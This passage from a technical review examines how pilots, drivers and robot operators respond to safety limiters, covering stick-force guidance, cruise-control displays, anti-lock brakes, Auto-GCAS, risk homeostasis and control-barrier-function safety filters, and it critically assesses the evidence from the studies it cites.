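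*Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) compared three groups of 12 private pilots on the same task. For four runs, one group had this guidance, one had the vibrations and one had neither. All three groups then flew four runs with an ordinary stick. The visual display stayed on throughout.

To combine the size and duration of each excursion, the researchers calculated

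S = ∫ (α − α_max) dt, counting only the time when α is above α_max

Zero is the best score. On this measure, 2 degrees beyond the limit for five seconds counts the same as 10 degrees beyond it for one second, although 10 degrees is a much deeper stall. The researchers therefore also reported the time beyond the limit and the highest angle.

| First run | Guidance compared with vibrations | Guidance compared with no feedback |
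|---|---|---|
| Combined excursion S | Better, p < 0.005 | Better, p = 0.10 |
| Time beyond alpha-max | Better, p < 0.005 | Better, p = 0.10 |
| Highest angle of attack | Better, p < 0.005 | Not significant |
| Height lost | Not significant | Not significant |

The right-hand column matters more for deciding whether guidance is better than an ordinary stick, and none of its results reaches the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The middle column may overstate the benefit of guidance, since the pilots with vibrations had the worst excursions of the three groups in the first run. The average height losses were 316 metres with guidance, 400 with vibrations and 394 with neither. Guidance also gave more consistent results, which would be valuable in an emergency if a larger trial confirmed it.

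The groups may not have been fully comparable. On the questions that appear in both papers, the vibration group's answers match those of the pilots in the second experiment who had vibrations first, so the researchers seem to have reused that group. The pilots without feedback were new, and they did better than the pilots in the second experiment who started without vibrations, so two groups of about a dozen pilots can differ noticeably even when neither has stick cues.

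The evidence that pilots came to depend on the guidance is also weaker than summaries suggest. The overview by Van Baelen and colleagues states that performance "degraded immediately" once the force was gone. In the detailed results, however, no safety measure worsened significantly between the fourth run, with guidance, and the fifth, without it, although the scores became more scattered. In the eighth run, three pilots from the guidance group triggered the stall warning, compared with one in each of the other groups. The groups' difference in height lost during that run came close to significance (p = 0.06).

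Pilots could still plausibly come to depend on these cues. In studies of simple movement tasks, people who receive the most feedback in training often do well while it lasts but worse when it stops, because they have learned to rely on it. From a vibration, pilots can tell which way to correct but must judge how far themselves, whereas a moving stick also gives them some indication of how far.

That would matter in an aircraft because the computers need sensor data to generate the stick forces. If they rejected their airspeed readings, as on Air France 447, the pilots could lose the force guidance along with the protection. Van Baelen and colleagues recommend using vibrations in training and providing force guidance at all times in flight, with some warning if it fails. Their results are consistent with both recommendations but do not establish either.

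One pilot without force feedback kept pulling back for more than 50 seconds while the stall warning sounded and the display showed the limit, and hit the simulation's floor in the experiment's only crash. Force feedback might have interrupted that pull. But another pilot, who had the feedback, pulled hard enough to reach the maximum force the designers allowed. Beyond that point, every stick position needed the same force, so the pilot could no longer feel how far back the stick was or sense any further warning. The feedback had saturated, like the autopilot on China Airlines flight 006. Van Baelen and colleagues suggest having the force keep rising slightly all the way to the stop.

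Eleven of the 12 guided pilots preferred to fly with the forces, although seven agreed at least slightly that they had been fighting them. Most pilots in every group thought the interface had improved their knowledge of the aircraft's limits, and the proportion was highest, at ten out of 12, in the group with no stick feedback. Anything the pilots in that group learned, or believed they had learned, must have come from the visual display and from practice.

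### Why the null results are hard to read

The third experiment gives an idea of how many pilots a clear answer would need. In the first run, guided pilots lost 78 metres less height than those without feedback. The standard deviations, which measure the spread within each group, were 108 and 194 metres. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual threshold, each group needs roughly

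n = 7.8 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

which gives about 63 pilots. With 12 in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 180 metres. It could easily have missed a benefit that would matter to a crew close to the ground.

Airline pilots are expensive and hard to recruit, so most studies use few of them or recruit other participants. Private pilots are easier to find, but they have to learn an unfamiliar airliner, and their learning can hide the effect of the device. As a check, the Delft researchers had one retired airline pilot with 18,000 flight hours complete the second experiment. He started at about the same level as the private pilots and outperformed them from his fourth run. The researchers concluded that their results probably apply to professionals too, but one pilot is weak evidence for that. An earlier study of a stick that stiffened near the limits found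 clearer benefits, but several of its participants were not pilots.

The first Delft experiment compared each pilot with and without the device, which removes some of the variation between people, but individual habits still dominated. One pilot held the stick fully back in windshear despite every warning, while another did not enter the angle-of-attack protection in any windshear run. A software fault also made the simulated controls oscillate in several runs. With 11 pilots, a few such runs can hide a real effect or create a false one.

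Professional pilots also routinely avoid limits. If most of them never reach the region where the stick stiffens, their scores will be the same with and without the device, however good it is. Researchers therefore force pilots towards the limit. The windshear procedure requires them to use nearly all the available lift, and the Delft icing scenario required them to fly as slowly as they thought safe. These tasks produce usable data, but they test pilots who are working at the limit on purpose, whereas the crews in many accidents had drifted towards it without noticing.

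Repeating the windshear scenario has a similar drawback. Pilots expect another windshear after the first, so only each pilot's first run provides much evidence about surprise. Even before that run, the Delft pilots had heard an explanation of the cues and read a windshear checklist. None of the three experiments tested whether a strong stick force would startle a crew who had not felt it for years.

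The null results therefore make a very large benefit from feeling a limit less likely, at least for prepared pilots who can also see the limit on a display, but they do not show that feeling it is useless. The NASA icing result is stronger, even though it came from only ten crews, because the display gave them information that their ordinary instruments lacked and that they could use minutes before the margin ran out.

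### Cruise control with visible limits

Adaptive cruise control can brake only so hard. If the car is closing on a steadily moving vehicle at a relative speed Δv and the gap is d, avoiding a collision requires a deceleration of at least

a = Δv² / (2d)

Suppose the system can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it needs a gap of about 17 metres. At 20 metres per second, it needs about 67 metres, four times as much. A driver who judges the margin by the gap alone could be badly wrong, and has little reason to think about the margin while the system is working smoothly.

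Seppelt and Lee's *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007) tested a graphical display of the quantities that determine this margin. The display continuously showed the time gap to the car ahead, the time to collision and the closing speed, combined in a shape that changed as the system neared its limits. In a simulator, the researchers compared driving with and without the display. In some runs the traffic required harder braking than the system could supply, and in others rain interfered with its sensor.

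In traffic, drivers with the display relied on the system more appropriately and tended to switch it off before it got into difficulty. When the situation exceeded the system's braking limit, they braked sooner and more consistently, and none crashed. Seppelt and Lee concluded that keeping drivers informed may work better than warning them at the last moment.

This comes closer to showing understanding than most of the flight experiments do. A driver who brakes on hearing an alarm may just be obeying it, but one who switches the system off in advance has probably recognised that the system will soon be unable to cope with the situation. Drivers with a continuous display also don't need to remember written explanations, and Beggiato and Krems found that such memories fade. They do still have to look at the display, and a short simulator session cannot show whether they would keep doing so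 after months of uneventful driving.

### Testing whether operators know the margin

None of these experiments measured how close an operator's estimate of the margin was to the true figure. The first Delft study came closest during its familiarisation flights. After trying out the cues, pilots closed their eyes and raised the nose as far as they could without crossing the limits. A pilot who stalled had not understood the cues. The researchers used the exercise to check the briefing, but repeating it with and without the cues would make a good experiment.

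Another method is to pause the simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the displays and ask the pilot how much slower the aircraft could fly before the limiter acted, and before it stalled. The error in each answer is the estimate minus the true margin. Its sign matters because an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. If half the pilots guess 15 knots too high and half guess 15 knots too low, the average error is zero although every pilot is wrong, so researchers would also need to report the spread.

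The two answers should have separate scores, because a pilot may know the distance to the limiter but not the built-in buffer. During the test, the pilot should also face something that moves the true margin, such as ice or a failed sensor, and then explain what has changed and why. Most pilots in NASA's stabiliser scenario would probably have done well on what had changed, since the new speed limit was in front of them, but badly on why.

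Finally, some pilots should repeat the test days later without the device. If their estimates are still good, they have learned something about the aircraft. If not, they were relying on the display or stick, which may be acceptable as long as it keeps working. The researchers would also have to watch how pilots behave when they can judge the margin more accurately, since a clear view of the terrain, for example, may lead them to accept a smaller clearance.

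## Whether operators use up a margin they can see or trust

Pilots who can see where a danger lies may choose to fly closer to it. In 2010 researchers at Delft tested a display that drew the aircraft's steepest possible climb over a picture of the terrain ahead. Comans (2017), in *Visualizing Rules, Regulations, and Procedures in Ecological Information Systems*, reports that collisions with the terrain fell to zero, but pilots also cleared it by a significantly smaller margin. A driver with better brakes might follow the car in front more closely, and a pilot with a dependable limiter might stop watching the margin it protects. If operators always responded this way, designers could improve their speed or comfort but not their safety.

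### How much of the gain people might use up

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, gave the most pessimistic answer in 1982. According to his theory of risk homeostasis, each person accepts a target level of risk in return for benefits such as arriving sooner. They adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive at this target. When engineers make cars safer, drivers perceive less risk, so they drive faster or more often until the perceived risk returns to the target. Wilde therefore predicted that accidents per head of population would fall permanently only if something lowered the target, such as a reward for years without an accident.

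Wilde's evidence included Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Road deaths fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend within about two years. Wilde attributed this to drivers overestimating the danger at first and relaxing as they gained experience.

Longer records fit the theory less well. In the United States, road deaths fell from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1972 to about 10 in 2014. But the theory is hard to refute, because a defender can reply that the target must have fallen too, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the target separately from the accidents it is supposed to explain.

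Behavioural adaptation is a weaker idea. In 1990 an OECD expert group defined it as behaviour that follows a change to the road system and that the people who made the change did not intend. The group concluded that adaptation usually reduces the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it. On this view, researchers have to measure the loss for each device.

In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a slower process, which doesn't require anyone to want a particular level of risk. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers want lower costs and staff want less effort, so variations that save money or effort tend to survive, and the work drifts towards the boundary of safe performance. If a system has several layers of protection, someone who uses up one of them sees no effect and has no reason to stop. A crane crew that is behind schedule might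 begin lifting 7.5 tonnes at a time instead of 6, find that nothing goes wrong, and come to regard the limiter's 8 tonnes as the normal working load. Rasmussen predicted this loss of margin wherever there is steady pressure and no visible penalty. He recommended making the boundary visible and letting people practise near it, because people under the same pressures would eventually use up any margin that designers added.

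Some arithmetic shows how much adaptation it takes to cancel a device's benefit. Suppose the device would prevent a fraction s of crashes if nobody changed their behaviour, and that people respond by getting into dangerous situations more often, by a fraction b. The crash rate then changes from R to

R × (1 − s) × (1 + b)

A device that prevents a fraction s of crashes loses its benefit when dangerous situations increase by a fraction b = s / (1 − s). If it prevents 10 per cent of crashes, an 11 per cent increase in dangerous situations cancels the benefit. If it prevents half, dangerous situations have to double, and if it prevents 98 per cent, they have to become 50 times as common. Adaptation can therefore easily cancel a small benefit but not a very large one, provided that the device works as well in the new situations as in the old.

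### Anti-lock brakes and stability control

Anti-lock brakes are a limiter in most cars. When a driver brakes so hard that a wheel is about to lock, the system repeatedly releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel, so the driver can still steer.

In the 1980s the German researchers Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm studied a Munich taxi fleet whose cabs were identical except that only some had anti-lock brakes. They randomly assigned most drivers to one kind of cab and rotated the rest between the two. The fleet had 747 accidents in three years, and the accident rate was slightly, but not significantly, higher for cabs with anti-lock brakes. Observers posing as passengers rode with 113 drivers along an 18-kilometre route. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more conflicts with other traffic.

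These observations are good evidence of adaptation, because the drivers did not know anyone was rating them. The accident count is weaker evidence that adaptation cancelled the whole benefit. If the two groups of cabs were equally large and drove equally far, chance could make their accident totals differ by about 14 per cent, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement. Taxi drivers also earn more by finishing trips sooner, so they may adapt more than other drivers.

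In 2009 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published a later analysis that covered far more vehicles, using crashes between 1995 and 2007. Anti-lock brakes reduced the overall crash rate of passenger cars by 6 per cent but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13 per cent, and fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads by 12 per cent, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9 per cent.

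That last increase could have come from drivers trusting their brakes and going faster, or from anti-lock brakes letting drivers steer while braking hard. If a driver panics and wrenches the steering wheel, a car with locked front wheels slides more or less straight on, but a car with anti-lock brakes turns and may leave the road. Crash statistics alone cannot separate the two explanations.

Even drivers who do speed up may keep part of the benefit. The distance a car needs to stop is

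d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the deceleration. Suppose that t is 1 second and that, on a wet road, better brakes raise a from 5 to 6 metres per second squared. The table also shows how fast the car would hit a pedestrian who steps out 40 metres ahead.

| Brakes and behaviour | Speed | Distance to stop | Speed at impact, 40 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
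| Old brakes | 72 km/h | 60 m | 51 km/h |
| Better brakes, same speed | 72 km/h | 53 m | 46 km/h |
| Better brakes, slightly faster | 75 km/h | 57 m | 51 km/h |
| Better brakes, faster still | 77 km/h | 60 m | 55 km/h |

At 75 km/h the driver stops in 3 metres less than before and hits the pedestrian no harder. At 77 km/h the stopping distance is back to 60 metres, so the driver might think they are as safe as before, but the impact is worse than with the old brakes. A driver who adjusts to the margin they can judge may lose more of another margin without noticing.

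Electronic stability control has a much better record. It brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid away from where the driver is steering. In 2011 NHTSA estimated that it reduced passenger cars' involvement in all police-reported crashes by 5 per cent and in fatal crashes by 23 per cent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, estimated in 2010 that it cut fatal crash involvement by a third.

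These figures already include any adaptation, because they come from real drivers who had the system. Wilde's prediction concerns deaths per head, not per vehicle, so he could object that people with safer cars might drive more. But owners would have to drive about 30 per cent further to cancel out a 23 per cent reduction in fatal crashes, which is hard to believe when most drivers rarely notice the system.

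### Physical limits and rules on the same display

Comans instead argues that pilots flew so low with the 2010 display because it showed them the terrain but not the clearance that safety rules require above it. Comans distinguishes causal constraints, which come from physics, from intentional constraints, which come from rules and procedures. A radio tower is a causal constraint because a pilot who flies into it crashes. Flying over a noise-sensitive area only breaks a rule, and a pilot with a failed engine may be right to do it. The required clearance above terrain is also an intentional constraint, and it provides a buffer in case, for example, an engine fails during the climb.

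If a display shows only the physical limit, the pilot can see how low it is possible to fly but not how low is sensible. If it shows only the rule, the pilot may wrongly conclude in an emergency that there is no way out. Comans therefore wanted to show both and make the difference obvious.

In the first experiment, 16 professional pilots flew a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engined aircraft, among fjords whose tops were at about 3,000 feet. Nine were business-jet pilots and seven had recently graduated. In the scenario, they had entered the wrong fjord, were low on fuel and had to climb out to reach the airport, which gave them a reason not to climb more than necessary. Both displays showed the terrain, where the aircraft was heading and how steeply it could climb. The new display added an amber layer extending 1,000 feet above the terrain, showing the required clearance. Nobody told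 the pilots to stay out of it. Their map gave 4,000 feet as the minimum safe altitude, and they could choose any route they considered safe and comfortable.

Each pilot made 16 runs, eight with each display. Some runs started with plenty of room to climb, and others required full power immediately. In half the runs, the aircraft's best climb angle also fell from 4.5 degrees to 1 degree during the climb.

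The amber layer significantly increased the smallest clearance above the terrain (F = 5.44, p < 0.05). In the easier runs, clearances below 900 feet became rare, occurring in one of 32 runs at each level of climb performance. The improvement was smaller in the harder runs. With the old display, pilots came within 500 feet of the terrain about ten times without realising it, and two others did so deliberately.

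The pilots still flew close to the limit. In 29 per cent of the easier runs, they changed to a power setting and climb angle that took them just over the top of the amber layer, which saved fuel. They were still following the edge of what the display showed, but that edge was now 1,000 feet higher. In the harder runs, some pilots knowingly cut through the top of the layer to take a shorter route, and one aimed into it because a smaller clearance felt comfortable. These pilots used up some of the buffer, but they could see how much. But once an aircraft was below the top of the layer, amber filled the upper part of the screen and hid the difference between a small breach and a dangerous one.

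A second experiment found no such increase in clearance. Eight experienced pilots and eight students used a side view of the aircraft's path that showed other aircraft as well as terrain. Half of the participants used a version that separated the physical limits from the rules, and half used one that mixed them. Each participant had to resolve four conflicts involving both terrain and traffic.

This distinction matters more for traffic than for terrain. The rules set a protected zone around each aircraft, extending 5 nautical miles to each side and 1,000 feet above and below. The aircraft fills less than 0.001 per cent of that volume, although the turbulence behind it makes more of the zone dangerous. The older display drew the whole zone as a solid obstacle, so a pilot flying between traffic and a mountain could not see that there was far more room to spare on the traffic side.

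The only two intrusions into a protected zone happened with the new display. One participant entered deliberately to get more clearance from the terrain, the kind of trade the display was meant to support. The other entered by mistake when the conflict seemed to be over. Flight paths varied less with the new display, which Comans took as a sign that participants understood the limits better.

Comans attributes the lack of a clear benefit to too little training, too few participants and badly chosen scenarios. In one scenario, the gap between the terrain and the traffic was so narrow that almost everyone flew the same path whichever display they used. These explanations are plausible, but Comans proposed them after seeing the result, so they do not make the result evidence for the idea.

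The instructions may also have mattered. In an earlier Delft experiment, Rijneveld and colleagues asked pilots to resolve conflicts safely while deviating as little as possible from the planned route. Pilots using the display that Comans later took as the baseline entered the terrain buffer in four of 42 possible cases. Comans asked only for solutions that felt safe, and nobody with that display entered a buffer, so the new display had no intrusions to prevent. The scenarios were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Rasmussen's view that people use up a margin when they are under pressure to save something.

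Both of Comans's experiments were short, whereas drift takes months or years. They show where pilots fly when they first see a rule drawn on a display, but not whether those pilots would keep respecting the amber layer after flying through it many times without harm.

### A limiter that waits until the last moment

A limiter that works only in emergencies gives the operator less to use up. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of a fighter when it is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it decides:

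1. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path over that map.
3. It builds a profile of the terrain that the aircraft could reach.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

The hard part of designing Auto-GCAS was choosing when it should act. The Air Force had already added several ground-warning systems to its fighters, but pilots kept flying working aircraft into the ground at the same rate. The warnings often sounded needlessly, so pilots switched them off, and a pilot who was unconscious or disoriented could not respond to them. Pilots can also switch off Auto-GCAS, and it cannot prevent a crash when it is off. Its designers therefore ranked three principles in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

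To find out what pilots would consider interference, engineers had them fly towards terrain at various speeds and angles, pull up when they reached their comfort limit, and rate their anxiety. The results fitted a single rule, that an automatic recovery was acceptable if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground. The allowance for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted recovery had to fit within those 1.5 seconds.

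A time-based rule gives very different heights for different dives. The following figures apply the pull-out formula used earlier for airliners to a hypothetical fighter flying at 450 knots over flat ground. They leave out the time needed to roll level and build up to 5 g.

| Dive angle | Height lost in a 5 g pull-out | Height lost in 1.5 seconds | Greatest acceptable height for a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
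| 5 degrees | 17 ft | 99 ft | 116 ft |
| 30 degrees | 590 ft | 570 ft | 1,160 ft |

A limiter that always acted at 1,160 feet would interrupt a great deal of normal low flying, while one fixed at 116 feet would act far too late in the steeper dive.

The late takeover also limits how much a pilot can gain by relying on the system. It acts at about the point where pilots say they would pull up themselves, so a pilot who left every pull-up to the computer would get at most 1.5 seconds closer to the ground. Test pilots told Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, that the system did not act before they would have. Pilots could still be less safe, however, if they paid less attention to the ground because they trusted the system to avoid it.

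Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. They warned that pilots who believed Auto-GCAS would always save them might fly more aggressively and misuse it as a combat tool. The system's benefit depends on pilots flying as they did before they had it.

### What happened to trust among F-16 pilots

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots in operational units. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, reports a total sample of about 500 and summarises each year.

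| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

The activation rate seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early faults worried them, and some units flew with it switched off. Trust grew as they heard about pilots it had saved, especially a student who lost consciousness and whose recovery was filmed. Pilots also practised triggering the same recovery by hand, so they learned what the manoeuvre felt like. The later samples were smaller, and part of the change may come from differences in who answered.

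Pilots can trust a system highly without becoming complacent. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) concluded from the first year that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a "healthy skepticism". But trust was only moderate then, and complacency would be more likely by the third year, when everyone trusted it. Interviews are also a poor way to detect complacency, since pilots may not notice that they are checking their height less often.

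The clearest sign that pilots might change how they fly concerns a cue on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, move towards each other as an automatic recovery approaches and meet when it is about to begin. Pilots liked the chevrons because showing the distance to the limiter directly made the system predictable. Lyons and colleagues cautioned that pilots "could use the chevrons to operate their aircraft with greater risk", since the chevrons show how close the ground is, but the test pilots had not reported doing this.

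Ho and colleagues reported the unanticipated finding that the cue had "the potential to change operational flight behavior". Lyons reports that by the third year pilots were using the chevrons in both training and operations for strafing, in which an aircraft dives towards a ground target while firing its gun. Neither Ho and colleagues nor Lyons states that pilots flew lower or pulled up later because of the cue.

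Strafing pilots might keep firing until the chevrons almost touch, which would use up the margin, or they might treat the chevrons as a signal to break off early, because an unexpected 5 g pull-up ruins the attack. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, explained that a strafing run triggers an automatic recovery if it is too slow and shallow or too fast and steep, but not if it is flown at the correct speed and angle. A pilot who uses the chevrons to stay at the correct speed and angle flies more safely than before. Comparing how low pilots were when they pulled up, using flight recordings from before and after the chevrons were introduced, would show which use is more common.

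The record of lives saved is easier to establish, although sources count differently. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gives the same number of F-16s and adds three single-seat F-22s. Together, these counts support a total of at most 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

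The F-22 cases are disputed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one, in which a disoriented pilot had rolled almost upside down at about 600 mph. In another, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered by hand. The F-22's version uses a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets in advance, so it is harder to tell whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. With only the F-22 case that Lockheed Martin accepts, the total is 13 aircraft and 14 pilots.

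A count of saves does not rule out adaptation, because some of the pilots might have been more careful without the system. But in the cases with published details, the pilot was unconscious, disoriented or looking for another aircraft, and had not decided to accept a smaller margin. The system also probably produced a large net gain. Engineers designed Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98 per cent of the ground collisions in past records, so near-collisions would have to become about 50 times as common to cancel its benefit. If it prevented only 80 per cent, a fivefold increase would be enough, but even that seems far more than the chevrons could cause. A specialist at AFRL said that the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions on the F-16 models that received it first. AFRL developed the system, so this is not an independent judgement, but under Wilde's theory the collisions should have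 come back.

### When people keep the margin

Operators are more likely to use up a safety gain if they can feel it as they work. In the 1990s, the Norwegian researchers Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo observed taxis on the road to Oslo's airport. Drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely than drivers without them, while airbags made no clear difference. Drivers can feel the improved braking on every trip, but an airbag does nothing until a crash. Most drivers and pilots seldom trigger stability control or Auto-GCAS, so these systems should lose less of their benefit than anti-lock brakes.

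Using up the margin must also bring some reward. Taxi drivers gain time and Comans's pilots saved fuel, but an unconscious pilot gains nothing by diving at the ground. Employers can make using up the margin less rewarding. In a fourth year of the Munich study, the taxi company made its drivers pay part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records. Accidents fell considerably in both kinds of cab. Wilde attributed this to a lower target level of risk, but the same fall would be expected if drivers were only responding to the penalties.

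Operators do not always work closer to a limit when they can see it. In Seppelt and Lee's cruise-control experiment, drivers who could see the system approaching its braking limit tended to take over earlier. They had nothing to gain by waiting, because a driver who lets the system reach its limit has to brake harder afterwards. When operators can gain by working near a limit, designers should expect them to work close to whatever line the display shows, and should place that line far enough from the physical limit for them to stay there safely. With Comans's amber layer, pilots could do this on the day they first used it. A cue like the chevrons marks the last moment before a takeover and leaves hardly any buffer beyond it, so pilots need training on how far from it to stay.

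## Safety filters in robots and AI-driven machines

Many robots have a safety filter, a limiter that checks each command against a model of the machine and its surroundings and makes the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. It starts earlier and corrects more gently than Auto-GCAS, which waits until the last moment and then takes over from the pilot completely.

### How a filter changes a command

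The filter needs a measure of safety, h, which is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. If u_op is the operator's command and u is the command the machine carries out, the filter solves this problem many times a second:

minimise (u − u_op)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The condition lets h fall quickly when h is large but only slowly when it is small, and the constant α sets the rate. A measure that works this way is called a control barrier function.

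Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall at speed u and is a distance h from it. Then dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. In the table, α is 0.5 per second and the operator is assumed to hold the stick at 2 metres per second throughout.

| Distance in the filter's model | Highest permitted speed | Robot's speed | True distance if the wall is 0.5 m nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3 m/s | 2 m/s | 5.5 m |
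| 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 3.5 m |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0 |

At 6 metres from the wall, the filter passes the operator's speed command unchanged. At 2 metres it cuts the command to 1 metre per second, although the operator has not moved the stick. Once the filter starts to act, the distance halves about every 1.4 seconds, so in theory the robot never reaches the wall.

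If the wall is half a metre nearer than in the model, the robot hits it at 0.25 metres per second, about four seconds after the filter first slowed it. The impact speed is α times the error in the model. With α at 2 per second, the filter would not change the same command until the robot was 1 metre from the modelled wall, and the robot would hit the real one at 1 metre per second. A filter that acts later gives the operator more freedom, but the same error in its model leads to a faster impact. An operator who watches only the robot's speed sees the same smooth slowdown wherever the real wall is.

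Operators may also find this kind of limit harder to learn than a crane's cut-out, because the point where it acts depends on the commanded speed. At 2 metres per second the filter starts to act 4 metres from the wall, and at 1 metre per second it starts at 2 metres. As with the crane, operators learn nothing new by pushing harder against the limit.

Computer controllers that learn by trial and error have the same difficulty. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, point out that a filter can turn several different unsafe commands into one action, so the controller gets little information about how to improve. Their alternative mixes the controller's command with a safe one:

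executed command = (1 − λ) × controller's command + λ × safe command

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. Until it reaches 1, changing the command still changes the result. A human operator might learn more from a mixture too, but the experiments trained only software.

### A racing study with 83 drivers

A filter that corrects gently should surprise the operator less than one that suddenly takes over. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, tested this in a realistic racing simulator with three groups of drivers:

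- 29 had a "last-resort" filter, which did nothing until the car was about to become impossible to save and then overrode the driver completely.
- 29 had a "human-centred" filter, which made smaller corrections earlier.
- 25 had no filter.

Both filters used the same learned estimate of safety, V. This is roughly the smallest gap to the track edge or another car that would occur from now on if the car were driven as safely as possible. The human-centred filter chose the command closest to the driver's that satisfied

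Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 V(x)

where x is the car's present state and Q is the same estimate if the car first carries out command u. A single command could therefore use up at most 30 per cent of the estimated margin.

Each driver drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in their group's condition, then another five without help. The drivers knew they might get AI assistance in the middle session, but not what kind.

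| | Human-centred filter compared with no filter | Human-centred filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sense of control | No significant difference | Significantly stronger |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

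The human-centred filter intervened for 30.3 per cent of the driving time, against 19.7 per cent for the last-resort filter. Drivers still felt more in control with the human-centred filter because its corrections were smaller, averaging 0.184 against 0.305 on a scale that combined steering, throttle and brake.

Oh and colleagues conclude that the human-centred filter does not compromise the sense of control compared with having no filter. This claim is stronger than the result supports, because drivers without a filter gave the highest average rating and the groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest difference. The comparison with the last-resort filter is more convincing because the measured corrections and the drivers' ratings agree.

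The study measured whether drivers felt in control, not whether they knew the margin. Drivers rated statements such as "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race". A driver could agree without knowing how late they could have braked, or that the filter had braked for them. Drivers also rated whether the assistant was predictable and whether its actions made sense, but the researchers didn't ask them to make predictions that could be checked.

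Such ratings can have little to do with what drivers know. Drivers without a filter also rated the assistant, even though they had no assistant, and found it significantly more predictable than drivers with the last-resort filter did. This comparison is weak, however, because answers to the two questions on predictability were hardly consistent with each other.

Both filters displayed arrows for their corrections to the steering and pedals, with longer arrows for larger corrections. The arrows showed drivers that the filter was acting and in which direction, but not how much margin remained before it would act. Every driver with a filter had the arrows, so the study cannot show whether they helped.

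The final session gives some indirect evidence of what drivers had learned. Average lap times improved again in the group that never had a filter, but got worse in both groups that had just lost one. The differences were not significant, although Oh and colleagues suggest that some drivers had relied on the filter instead of improving. Lap time is a poor measure of how well drivers know the margin, because a driver who knows it exactly may still choose to leave more of it unused. Asking drivers to mark the latest safe braking point before each corner would have been a more direct test.

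### Making the filter's action visible or felt

In a typical filter the machine carries out the corrected command. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, instead let a drone obey its operator and use the filter only to calculate a force on the operator's hand:

F = k (u_safe − u_op)

Here u_safe is the command the filter would have chosen and k sets the strength of the force. The filter becomes a soft limit that the operator can feel and push through.

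In the wall example, the operator can tell from the force how far a command exceeds the permitted one, but still has to look to know how near the wall is. An operator commanding 2 metres per second at 2 metres from the wall feels a force of k, because the filter would have allowed only 1 metre per second. An operator commanding 1.5 metres per second at 1 metre feels the same force.

Zhang and Tron also let users choose how early and how strongly the force acts. Users replay a recorded flight and mark the forces they would have preferred at a few moments, and software adjusts the filter's settings to match. In simulation and hardware tests, this brought the forces closer to users' preferences. But people may prefer a force that gives them less warning. And if someone chooses stronger forces near pedestrians than near walls, a given force no longer corresponds to a single distance.

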